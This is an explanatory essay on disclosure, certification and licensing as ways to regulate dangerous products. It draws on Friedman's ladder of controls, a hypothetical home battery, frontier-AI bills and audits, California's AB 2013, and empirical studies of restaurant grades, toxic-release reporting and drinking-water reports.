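# Disclosure and certification as alternatives to licensing dangerous technologies

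## What separates disclosure, certification and licensing?

A government that wants firms to make a dangerous product safer has three main tools short of a ban. Disclosure requires firms to publish or report information, but they don't need anyone's approval to go ahead. In certification, a qualified outsider states that a product or firm meets a stated standard. Licensing forbids an activity or product until an authority permits it. Cars, medicines, company shares and kitchen appliances all reach the market under some mixture of the three.

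Disclosure, certification and licensing differ in who can reject a product, when, and on what evidence. Under disclosure, buyers, insurers and courts can individually reject it, usually once it is on sale, based on what the firm has published. A certifier can refuse its mark before the sale, based on tests, but the refusal stops the product only if customers value the mark or the law requires it. A licensing authority can block the product before it goes on sale, and the applicant normally has to supply the evidence. An unanswered question therefore keeps a product off the market under licensing, whereas under disclosure the product stays on sale until somebody makes a case against it.

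Artificial intelligence has revived the choice between disclosure, certification and licensing because a few companies now build systems that could harm people who never used them, and those companies hold most of the evidence about the danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes one camp that wants to spare developers "burdensome licensing regimes". A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to disclose when their models behave dangerously.

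### Friedman's ladder

The standard distinction comes from the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which separates three levels of control that a state can place on an occupation. Under registration, people who do a certain kind of work must put their names on an official list, and the state cannot refuse to list anyone. In Friedman's example, a passenger robbed by a taxi driver can identify him by the number in the cab. Under certification, a government agency vouches for a person's skill but cannot stop anyone else from doing the same work. In most American states at the time, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could use the title certified public accountant (CPA). Licensing, the strictest level, makes it illegal to do the work without a licence, with a fine or jail as the penalty.

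A statute's title is a poor guide to whether it provides for disclosure, certification or licensing. Rottenberg (1962), in *The Economics of Occupational Licensing*, quotes the Illinois Physical Therapy Registration Act, which was certification in Friedman's terms because it stopped people from calling themselves registered physical therapists without the state's approval but left them free to practise physical therapy. Rottenberg added that such a law might still keep people out of the trade if enough patients came to believe that only registered therapists were competent.

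Friedman thought certification could achieve nearly all the legitimate aims of licensure. A certifier can tell customers who cannot judge doctors themselves which ones have passed a test, while leaving them free to choose others. If certified doctors then make the test needlessly hard, the gap in price widens until patients switch to uncertified ones, which limits what certified doctors can charge. Licensure removes that limit, and Cox and Foster, reviewing occupational regulation for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that it frequently raises prices.

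Friedman took one argument for licensure seriously. He considered a bad physician who harms only the patient to be a matter between the two of them, but one who sets off an epidemic causes third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither bought nor sold the product or service. Friedman still doubted that any case for licensure over certification could succeed, because information lets customers choose for themselves. That reason answers the worry about ignorant customers but not the worry about epidemics, since certification does little for people who catch a disease from another physician's patient. *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (Svorny 1997), a survey of the economic literature, accordingly includes the spread of disease in a short list of arguments that favour licensure over certification.

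### One battery under five regimes

The ladder also applies fairly easily to things. Friedman cited the Good Housekeeping seal and private testing laboratories as certifiers of products, and Rottenberg noted that New York City licensed billiard tables. Firms need two extra rungs, disclosure and self-certification. Disclosure makes a firm reveal what it knows about its product, whereas registration records who the firm is. Self-certification is a firm's own legally binding declaration that its product meets the standard. The reference site Standards Portal lists it under its trade name, the supplier's declaration of conformity.

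A hypothetical suitcase-sized lithium-ion battery stores solar power in a home's garage. If a cell overheats, the fire can burn down the house and the one next door.

| Regime | What the maker must do | If the maker does nothing | After a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish test results, known faults and past fires | It may go on selling, but the regulator can fine it for the missing report | Victims sue; the regulator asks whether the published information was true and complete |
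| Self-certification | Test the battery, keep the records and sign a declaration that it meets the standard | It may not lawfully sell, though nobody checks until something prompts them to | Inspectors demand the records and can punish a false declaration |
| Voluntary certification | Nothing; it may pay a laboratory to test the battery and lend its mark | It sells without the mark, perhaps more cheaply and in fewer shops | Victims sue; the laboratory may withdraw its mark |
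| Mandatory certification | Pass an approved laboratory's tests before sale | It may not lawfully sell | The laboratory suspends the certificate, and the regulator asks whether the laboratory is fit to issue any |
| Licensing | Apply to an authority with evidence that the battery is safe enough | It may not lawfully sell, even if nobody has found a fault | The authority suspends or revokes the licence |

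Self-certification falls outside the strict definition of certification because no outsider takes part, but it adds a standard to disclosure. A maker that only has to disclose can truthfully publish that one in a thousand of its batteries catches fire and keep selling them. If it has to declare conformity to a standard that sets a tighter limit, it cannot lawfully sell those batteries.

Victims can sue under all five regimes, but disclosure and voluntary certification rely most on lawsuits, which deter a firm only up to the amount it can pay. A start-up with $2 million that burns down a $50 million apartment block can lose only its $2 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it is unable to pay for the harm it causes.

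Once the law demands a certificate, somebody has to decide whose certificates count. Accreditation is official approval of the auditors or certifiers themselves. Standards Portal describes it as a third party's formal attestation that a testing or certifying body is competent to do particular tasks. (The vocabulary is unlucky. In certification the "third party" is the independent checker, as opposed to the maker and the buyer. In third-party harm it is the neighbour whose house burns down.)

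### Where the categories run together

Real home batteries fit more than one row of the table. In the United States, the model codes for house-building and fire safety require a home battery to be listed and labelled under UL 9540, a standard from the private safety organisation UL. According to UL's *2021 Residential ESS Requirements* (2021), the same codes cap a single unit at 20 kilowatt-hours and require three feet between units, unless a test report supports a smaller gap. These rules govern installation, so a shop may be free to stock an unlisted battery. But nobody can lawfully install one in a town that has adopted the codes, so it will have few buyers there. UL 9540 is therefore a certification in form but in effect a permission granted by a private body. Governments can also make private standards a condition of public permits. Because governments are slow to adopt new fire codes,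 the trade association ACP (2025) has been urging them to require compliance with the energy-storage fire code in permits for large battery sites.

A disclosure law can likewise keep a power to forbid in reserve. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, and the bill sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. It would bar a large developer from developing or deploying such a model before filing a statement with the Commerce Department. Although this requirement resembles a licence, it is registration in Friedman's sense, because the statement covers only the firm's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the official who receives it no ground for refusal.

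The power to block a model is in another part of the bill, on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could halt a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, though none of these would need permission to begin. Licensing boards can also suspend a licence long after granting it. Svorny distinguishes control over entry from control over how people work once they are in and from discipline for bad outcomes. An emergency order allows intervention later without control over entry. If the official is slow, short of staff or unsure, a product that needs a licence waits, while one subject only to an emergency order goes ahead.

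### Two ways to be wrong

Each of these regimes can let a harmful product through or keep a good one out. Friedman's epidemic is an example of the first error. He illustrated the second with a story about a meeting of lawyers, where a colleague argued that strict admission standards were like an absurd ban on selling any car below the standard of a Cadillac. A member of the audience approved of the analogy and said that of course the country could afford nothing but Cadillac lawyers. Friedman objected that professions look only at the quality of the service people receive and overlook those who get none.

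A little arithmetic shows how the errors trade off. Let *p* be the share of new designs that are dangerous, *H* the harm that a dangerous design does on the market, and *B* the benefit of a safe one. Let *a* be the chance that the regime passes a dangerous design and *b* the chance that it blocks a safe one. The average cost of error per design is

*p* × *a* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *B*

A stricter regime usually lowers *a*, the share of dangerous designs it lets through, and raises *b*, the share of safe designs it blocks. In an invented example, one battery design in twenty is dangerous, a dangerous design does $100 million of damage and a safe one is worth $10 million. Disclosure that lets through 60 per cent of the dangerous designs and blocks none of the safe ones costs $3 million per design. A licence that lets through 10 per cent of the dangerous designs and blocks 30 per cent of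 the safe ones costs $3.35 million, so disclosure is slightly better. If a dangerous design does $1 billion of damage instead, and both regimes let through and block the same shares as before, disclosure costs $30 million per design and the licence $7.85 million, so the licence is better.

Disclosure is more likely to let harm through, because it doesn't stop the sale and readers can miss or ignore what the firm publishes. Voluntary certification has the same weakness, though it gives some protection to buyers who look for the mark. Licensing is more likely to keep good products out, because applicants face fees, delays and cautious officials. The effect of mandatory certification depends heavily on how the standard is written. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a US government primer, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) compare a rule that sets the pressure a water pipe must withstand with one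 that requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which would exclude sound stainless steel pipe.

Svorny points out that strict rules can also lower the quality they are meant to protect, because the average quality of what people use can fall if enough customers are pushed towards do-it-yourself remedies or the black market. Friedman made the same point about medicine, where a shortage of trained doctors means that untrained people do some of the treating. A homeowner who cannot afford a licensed battery might wire together cells from a scrapped car, and a regulator's count of approved designs would not include it.

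### Keeping the rules and having good rules

An audit is an outsider's check of a firm's records, conduct or product against a stated standard, and it can be no better than that standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element, a laboratory can do its job properly and still pass a dangerous pot.

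AI developers often write the rule themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. It distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether the company does what its framework commits it to, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are enough to deal with the risk. If a framework promises a yearly test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, a compliance auditor looks for the dated test report. An adequacy assessor has to decide whether once a year is often enough and whether the test would catch a dangerous model, which requires a view of the danger itself.

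Homewood and colleagues prefer the word "review" for checks against a company's own voluntary rules, because "audit" tends to imply legal duties and a higher level of assurance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" for both kinds of check and want auditors to do both. They argue that checking claims achieves little if a company claims only something like "we thought about safety before deploying this system". A compliance audit on its own rewards vagueness, since a company that makes fewer specific promises is less likely to fail.

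The *FRONTIER Act* would require large developers to hire an outsider each year to audit compliance with their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, or IVO, a government-licensed private body that assesses AI developers. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance and monitoring are adequate. The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill directs the IVO at least as much to a company's policies and practices as to its models, so an advocate of the idea oversells it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* by calling it an "independent crash test of the products themselves". If an IVO found a developer's safeguards inadequate, it would report the failure to the Commerce Department and recommend corrections, but it could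 not stop the developer. If the danger were imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary, who could then decide whether to issue an emergency order.

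## How can publishing information make a dangerous product safer?

Publishing a report does nothing to a product directly. The product gets safer only if somebody reads the report and responds in a way that makes the danger expensive for the firm. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call this sequence an "action cycle", in which people use new information to change what they do, and the firm notices and reacts. For a dangerous product it has five steps:

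1. The firm measures the hazard.
2. It reports the result truthfully.
3. Somebody outside the firm reads the report and understands it.
4. That person can do something about it.
5. What they do costs the firm enough to change its conduct.

Suppose the maker of a home battery estimates from its test data and warranty claims that one battery in a thousand will catch fire during its life, and prints that figure on the box. A shopper sees it beside a rival's figure of one in ten thousand, understands the difference and pays a little more for the rival. If enough shoppers do the same, the maker loses more in sales than better cells would cost, so it buys them.

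If each of the five steps independently had an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole sequence would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the steps affect one another, since managers who expect a bad reaction may act before anybody has read the published information. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out.

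A law that makes firms publish the faults they know of may also need to prescribe tests, because it gives firms a reason not to look for more faults. Readers also need figures they can compare, and only a government can compel every firm to use the same measure, format and timetable. Some hazards are hard to count. Several American states have made hospitals report medical errors, but it can take a long investigation to tell an error from a bad outcome that was nobody's fault, and there are often few witnesses.

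### Who can make a danger expensive?

To refuse a dangerous product, buyers need a figure they understand when they are choosing and a safer product they can afford. A technical report on a regulator's website rarely gives them such a figure, so they often depend on journalists or consumer groups to explain it. Employees can refuse the work or press for changes, but only if they have another job to go to or some power in their current one. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had little choice about where they worked or under what conditions.

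Investors who learn of a hazard can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the firm to raise money. They have more patience for technical documents than shoppers do, and can pay analysts to read them. But investors are concerned with how much the hazard will cost the firm, which may be far less than the losses to everyone else. Insurers have a similar interest, and can raise a firm's premium or refuse to cover it. To set a price, though, they need records of past losses from many similar products. House fires are common enough to supply such records, but insurers largely have to guess when a hazard has never caused a loss.

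Courts can order a firm to pay only if somebody sues. The plaintiff usually has to show an injury and connect it to the product, and a published test result can help prove that the firm knew of the danger. For that reason, the firm's lawyers may want the report to be vague. Sometimes the plaintiff is a competitor. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that American consumers cannot sue under federal law over misleading food labels. Competitors can, and the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice.

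Regulators need staff who can judge a report and the legal power to act on it. A law that only requires disclosure doesn't let them stop a hazard that the firm has reported truthfully, but they can use the figures to argue for a stricter law or, if they have inspection powers, to decide which factories to inspect.

### Would firms speak up anyway?

According to a well-known argument called unravelling, governments do not need to force disclosure. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Buyers should suspect the worst of a seller who discloses nothing, so every seller with something better to report will report it.

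Suppose that sellers' products are spread evenly on a safety scale from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own score and can prove it for free, nobody can lie, and buyers pay one dollar for each point of safety they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay $50. A seller with a score of 90 then loses $40 by staying silent, so it publishes its score, as does everyone else above 50. Buyers now know that a silent seller's score is between 0 and 50, so they pay it only $25. Everyone above 25 therefore publishes, the price paid to silent sellers falls to $12.50, and the process continues until only a seller with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

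If disclosure costs money, the process stops partway. Let it cost $10 to test the product and prove the result, and let *t* be the quality at which a seller does equally well by publishing or by staying silent. Everyone below *t* is silent, so buyers expect an average of *t*/2 from silent sellers and pay them that. A seller at *t* who publishes receives *t* and spends $10. The two choices are equal when

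*t* − 10 = *t*/2

which gives *t* = 20. A seller with a quality of 30 clears $20 by publishing and would get only $10 by staying silent. One with a quality of 15 would clear $5 by publishing, so it keeps quiet and takes the $10. The worst fifth of sellers stay silent. Buyers don't overpay them on average, since they pay $10 for products with an average quality of 10, but they cannot tell a 19 from a 2. If proof cost $50, nobody would publish at all.

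On this reasoning a mandate adds little, because buyers already think less of the firms it would force to disclose. But the reasoning assumes that buyers are suspicious enough of firms that disclose nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were too trusting when they heard nothing. Senders seem to have known this, since their beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

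The dollar example shows why it matters if buyers trust silent sellers even a little too much. Suppose buyers never value a silent seller's product below $40. Even if disclosure is free, every seller whose product is worth less than that will stay silent and collect $40 for a product worth $20 on average.

The receivers were too trusting when they had no repeated feedback, and buyers usually have none about rare dangers. Someone who buys coffee every week can learn what an unlabelled packet is generally like, but hardly anyone buys enough home batteries to learn what a maker's silence about fires means. Buyers may also not know that there was anything to disclose, or how much products differ. A mandate deals with these problems by requiring firms to disclose. A commentary on the economics site VoxEU makes a more modest proposal, that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound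 of silence". A regulator could do this by naming the firms that had declined to report. Both approaches still require customers to read the information.

### Do people read what firms must publish?

Publishing information mostly does not make dangerous products safer, according to two American law professors. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred statutes requiring disclosure in just three states, covering everyone from mortgage lenders to dog breeders, and reviewed the research on whether such rules work. In one of their examples, a software company put a clause in its licence agreement promising $1,000 to a user who responded. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. They also cite a study of online contracts in which about one person in a thousand scrolled through the terms. Those few spent a median of 29 seconds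 on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words.

Extra effort to explain disclosed information helps less than one might hope. In another example, researchers wanted patients to understand how their health plans paid doctors. They mailed patients the information, went over it with them by phone and gave them simple quizzes, but most patients still could not answer more than half of the questions.

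Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure fails by its nature, because legislators, firms and readers all have to do difficult things well. Legislators face pressure after every sad story, and disclosure lets them act with little opposition and at almost no cost to the treasury. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state their interest rates and fees. Legislators then require too much disclosure, since they can always imagine a reader whom one more fact would help. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". They also fear that disclosure drives out better regulation. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote more bluntly that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

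Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) accept in *Targeting Transparency* that many disclosure policies fail, but they think it is possible to predict which will work. In 2004, after examining eight American schemes, they and their colleague Elena Fagotto had concluded that information has to fit into decisions people are already making. A diner in Los Angeles sees a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the restaurant's window before sitting down, and can go elsewhere. A patient choosing a hospital usually relies on a doctor or friends, can go only where insurance and distance allow, and often falls ill unexpectedly. Publishing a hospital's error rate may therefore change fewer choices than posting a restaurant's hygiene grade, even if the error rate matters far more.

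The information also has to affect decisions inside the firm. Managers need to notice that they are losing customers, work out why and be able to respond. A carmaker whose sales fall because of a poor rollover rating may need three or four years to bring out a new design. People can also use a label without achieving what the legislators wanted. Fung and colleagues give the example of shoppers who read the nutrition label and pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which does little for their heart health.

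Critics and defenders of disclosure disagree less than they seem to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that nutrition labelling has been relatively successful, though they doubt how much of the change in diets it caused. They mainly criticize standard forms meant to guide inexperienced people through complicated decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, calls their claim that disclosure almost never works "far too broad" and distinguishes two purposes. Static disclosure is meant to help people choose among the products already on sale, while dynamic disclosure is meant to give sellers a reason to improve those products.

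The dynamic purpose of disclosure, which is to push makers to improve their products, matters more for safety because a better battery also protects people who never looked at the box. If one shopper in ten avoids brands with a bad fire record, a maker may fix every battery it sells to win back those sales. This could happen even if surveys showed that the average customer understood nothing. But one shopper in a thousand is probably too few to influence a manufacturer, so the evidence about unread contracts still counts heavily against any safety disclosure that resembles a contract, though less against a letter grade posted in a window.

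### What AI developers say about their training data

California's AB 2013 shows how a disclosure rule can go wrong at nearly every step. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to build their systems. It concerns privacy and copyright more than physical danger, but it depends on the same sequence of measuring, reporting, reading and reacting. Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in such laws as gaps in specification, enforcement and impact.

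The specification gap is the difference between what a disclosure is meant to achieve and what the law requires firms to disclose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a system on her book needs a way to ask about that book, but AB 2013 gives her only a general statement on whether the data includes copyrighted work. After objections about trade secrets and vague definitions, the legislature had weakened the bill to require "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description". Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material. OpenAI's statement was similarly general. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect anybody's personal data or copyright. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced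 firms to give away trade secrets.

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but names no agency to enforce this. The state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking its transparency rules. A developer that discloses fully may also give evidence to people who want to sue it for copyright infringement, so it can be cheaper to disclose too little and risk the penalty. Outsiders cannot easily check a summary by questioning the finished model, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

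Campaigners for AI transparency often cite the nutrition label as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out that its enforcement has been poor too. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nonetheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The nutrition label, which sceptics of disclosure favour as an exception, therefore still relies heavily on trust in food companies.

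The impact gap is that an accurate and useful disclosure can still change nothing. Many AI developers train on as much of the internet as they can collect, so a customer who objects to this may find no good alternative. Firms can also change the paperwork instead of the product. After the United States began requiring food labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. This leaves people with the allergy fewer foods they can safely choose.

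Shen and colleagues wrote just as AB 2013 came into force, so they could examine what the companies published but not how readers later used it. Their proposed fixes include a single responsible agency with enough money, penalties proportional to the violation, and a standard format for disclosures. They would also design disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who can explain them to the public.

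### When the danger falls on someone else

Even with those improvements, disclosure makes a product safer only if someone who reads it wants to avoid the danger. Buyers generally want to avoid a battery that could burn down their own house, but they have less reason to avoid one that threatens only the house next door.

Suppose a safer battery costs $800 more and prevents one fire for every thousand batteries sold. A fire does $400,000 of damage to the buyer's house and $600,000 to the neighbour's, so on average each safer battery saves the buyer $400 and the neighbour $600. The safer battery is worth having because it prevents $1,000 of damage for $800, but a buyer who counts only personal losses will choose the cheaper one. A clearer label would not change that choice, because the buyer already understands the figures.

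Unravelling also fails. If customers won't pay extra to protect their neighbours, a maker gains nothing by proving that its battery is safe for them and loses nothing by staying silent. Investors and insurers will care about harm to neighbours only if the firm is likely to have to pay for it.

Some buyers care about their neighbours, and the neighbours can read the report themselves. But the neighbours aren't the ones buying the product, so they can't respond by refusing to buy it. They have to embarrass the firm in public, campaign for a stricter rule, or sue, which works only up to the amount the firm can pay. They may need an organised group to do this for them, and Weil and colleagues warn that such groups' aims can differ from those of the people they claim to represent. Companies may cut pollution to protect their reputations, but Fung and colleagues doubt that they would do so merely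 because residents were moving away, since that is unlikely to affect profits. Weil and colleagues suggest that a ban may be more appropriate for hazards, such as mercury in food, that would remain unacceptable if only some people responded to the information.

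## Did public safety and pollution reports change what firms did?

When a government makes firms publish a figure, the figure usually improves. It is much harder to tell whether the danger has fallen too, because firms can often improve the figure without making anything safer, and the danger might have fallen without the requirement. Researchers have studied both problems in four American schemes, covering restaurant hygiene, toxic pollution, drinking water and heart surgery.

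Researchers usually compare the change among firms that had to disclose with the change over the same years among similar firms that did not. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the new rule.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a hygiene grade card in the window, and inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

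Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with sales-tax records. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Afterwards, where the law required display, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A-grade restaurants and 0.7 per cent at B-grade ones, and fell by 1 per cent at C-grade ones. Customers evidently looked at the cards, so restaurants had a financial stake in their grades. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5 per cent.

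But inspectors knew that too, and may have started giving higher scores. The county had also changed its scoring rules twice within a year, and it gave cards to every restaurant it inspected, so there were no ungraded restaurants whose scores could be compared. Jin and Leslie therefore used hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors could not influence. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and foodborne admissions with admissions for other digestive disorders, and found that the grades had cut foodborne admissions by about 20 per cent.

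This became the favourite example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61 per cent of the adoption debates they identified. The three researchers had believed the result themselves, and re-examined it only because they were planning their own trial and couldn't understand why hospital data from Seattle looked so much noisier.

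They reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. In the longer series, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began. It peaked around 1994, and investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Salmonella then declined across Southern California for years. In 1998, the first year of grading, reported cases fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by about 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no such decline. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore made grading appear to have caused a decline that came from the outbreak ending.

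As a check, Ho and colleagues ran the original model on the other Southern Californian counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect was a reduction about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also corrected the model itself. Let *F* be the change in the logarithm of foodborne admissions after January 1998, and *D* the same change for other digestive disorders. With Southern California as the comparison, the effect of grading should be

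(*F* in Los Angeles − *F* in Southern California) − (*D* in Los Angeles − *D* in Southern California)

Foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and elsewhere in the south, while digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect is therefore 0.01, or practically nothing. However, Jin and Leslie's model left out a term, so it applied the same trend to both kinds of illness in the comparison region, an average fall of 0.05. Against that average, foodborne admissions in Los Angeles seem to have fallen by an extra 0.15 and digestive admissions to have risen by an extra 0.14. Subtracting the digestive change from the foodborne change gives −0.29, an apparent fall of about a quarter.

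When Ho and colleagues restored the missing term but kept all of California as the comparison and the original list of diseases, the estimated effect of mandatory grades fell from about 27 per cent to about 18 per cent, which was still statistically significant. The effect disappeared when they also either switched the comparison to Southern California or added campylobacter, a common foodborne bacterium that the original study had left out.

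Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, accepted that the fall was insignificant when measured against the rest of Southern California, but suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in the surrounding counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible because the decline began in 1994 and covered ten counties and 55,000 square miles. The full decline also appeared in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had not yet reached most of the county's 20,000 restaurants. Their objection seems right, which leaves no good evidence either way on whether the Los Angeles grades prevented illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and Ho and colleagues conceded in a working paper that better designs lacked the statistical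 power to detect even substantial effects.

The correction has spread more slowly than the original finding. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, which recommends grading to local policymakers, cites a 13.1 per cent fall in hospitalisations in Los Angeles. That figure comes from a 2005 version of the analysis, which Ho and colleagues found had the same faults.

### A randomised trial around Seattle

King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant grades in 2017. Political pressure meant that every area had to be graded, so Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, randomised the order in which four regions received grades. They drew the regions so that past trends in foodborne illness were closely matched, and estimated that the design would detect a 20 per cent effect 85 per cent of the time.

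Reported illness rose slightly as grades were introduced, though the rise could easily have been chance. The data were consistent with a fall of at most 7 per cent. The county also hired outside inspectors, trained in part by the FDA, who spent 18 months observing how restaurants handled food, without issuing grades or reports, and found no detectable improvement.

The county's inspectors meanwhile recorded far fewer of the "red" violations that determined a restaurant's grade, and about as many of the "blue" ones that did not. If kitchens had become cleaner, the outside inspectors should have noticed. Handan-Nader and colleagues think grading more likely made official inspectors reluctant to record serious violations. There are signs of this elsewhere. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, and the Transparency Policy Project summarises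 the result as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

The trial's main weakness was its short length. Each region started only a few months before the next, and a restaurant's grade depended on its last four inspections, so a restaurant that improved immediately might have waited a long time for a better grade. The trial is good evidence against a large, immediate drop in illness of the kind claimed for Los Angeles, but weaker evidence against a small or gradual one.

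Diners' inattention doesn't explain the result well, at least if those diners resemble the ones in San Francisco. *Digitizing Disclosure*, an evaluation done with the city and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9 per cent and made a restaurant less likely to earn a second warning. The second warning depended on the official inspection score, so this finding doesn't show whether fewer people fell ill.

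### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The law sets no limit on the releases.

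When the first figures came out in June 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, according to Hamilton (1995) in *Pollution as News*. Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Over the programme's first decade, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by more than 40 per cent.

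It is unclear how much of that decline was real, or how much of it the inventory caused. Firms may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so reported releases can fall just because a firm changed its formula. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match a drop in the readings. Firms also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a threshold amount of it, so the published total falls even if they still release it. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

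It is even harder to show that the inventory caused firms to cut emissions. It began everywhere at once, and nobody had collected comparable figures before, so researchers have no unaffected group or earlier baseline for comparison. Other policies could also have reduced emissions. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and soon afterwards the EPA asked companies to make voluntary cuts in 17 of the listed chemicals. The share-price evidence is the most persuasive because it links a fall in a particular firm's share price to that firm's later conduct, but it too relies on self-reported emissions.

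### Annual reports on drinking water

Since 1999 American water suppliers have had to prepare a yearly report for their customers that lists any breach of federal drinking-water standards. The disclosure requirements vary with the supplier's size, which gives researchers a comparison that the toxics inventory lacks. Suppliers serving up to 500 people need only provide the report on request. Larger suppliers must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Those serving 10,000 or more must mail it to customers, and those serving 100,000 or more must also put it online.

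Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Having to mail their reports led large suppliers to reduce total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Before the rule, these suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years.

In a later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) used records from 46,900 water systems between 1990 and 2001. They paired each system above a size threshold with a similar one below it, matching on region, ownership, water source and past violations. The requirement to publish cut health violations by 33 per cent, from about twelve a year per hundred systems to about eight. The effect appeared at once and lasted through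 the four years observed. As a check like the one in Los Angeles, they tested false earlier start dates for the rule and found no effect.

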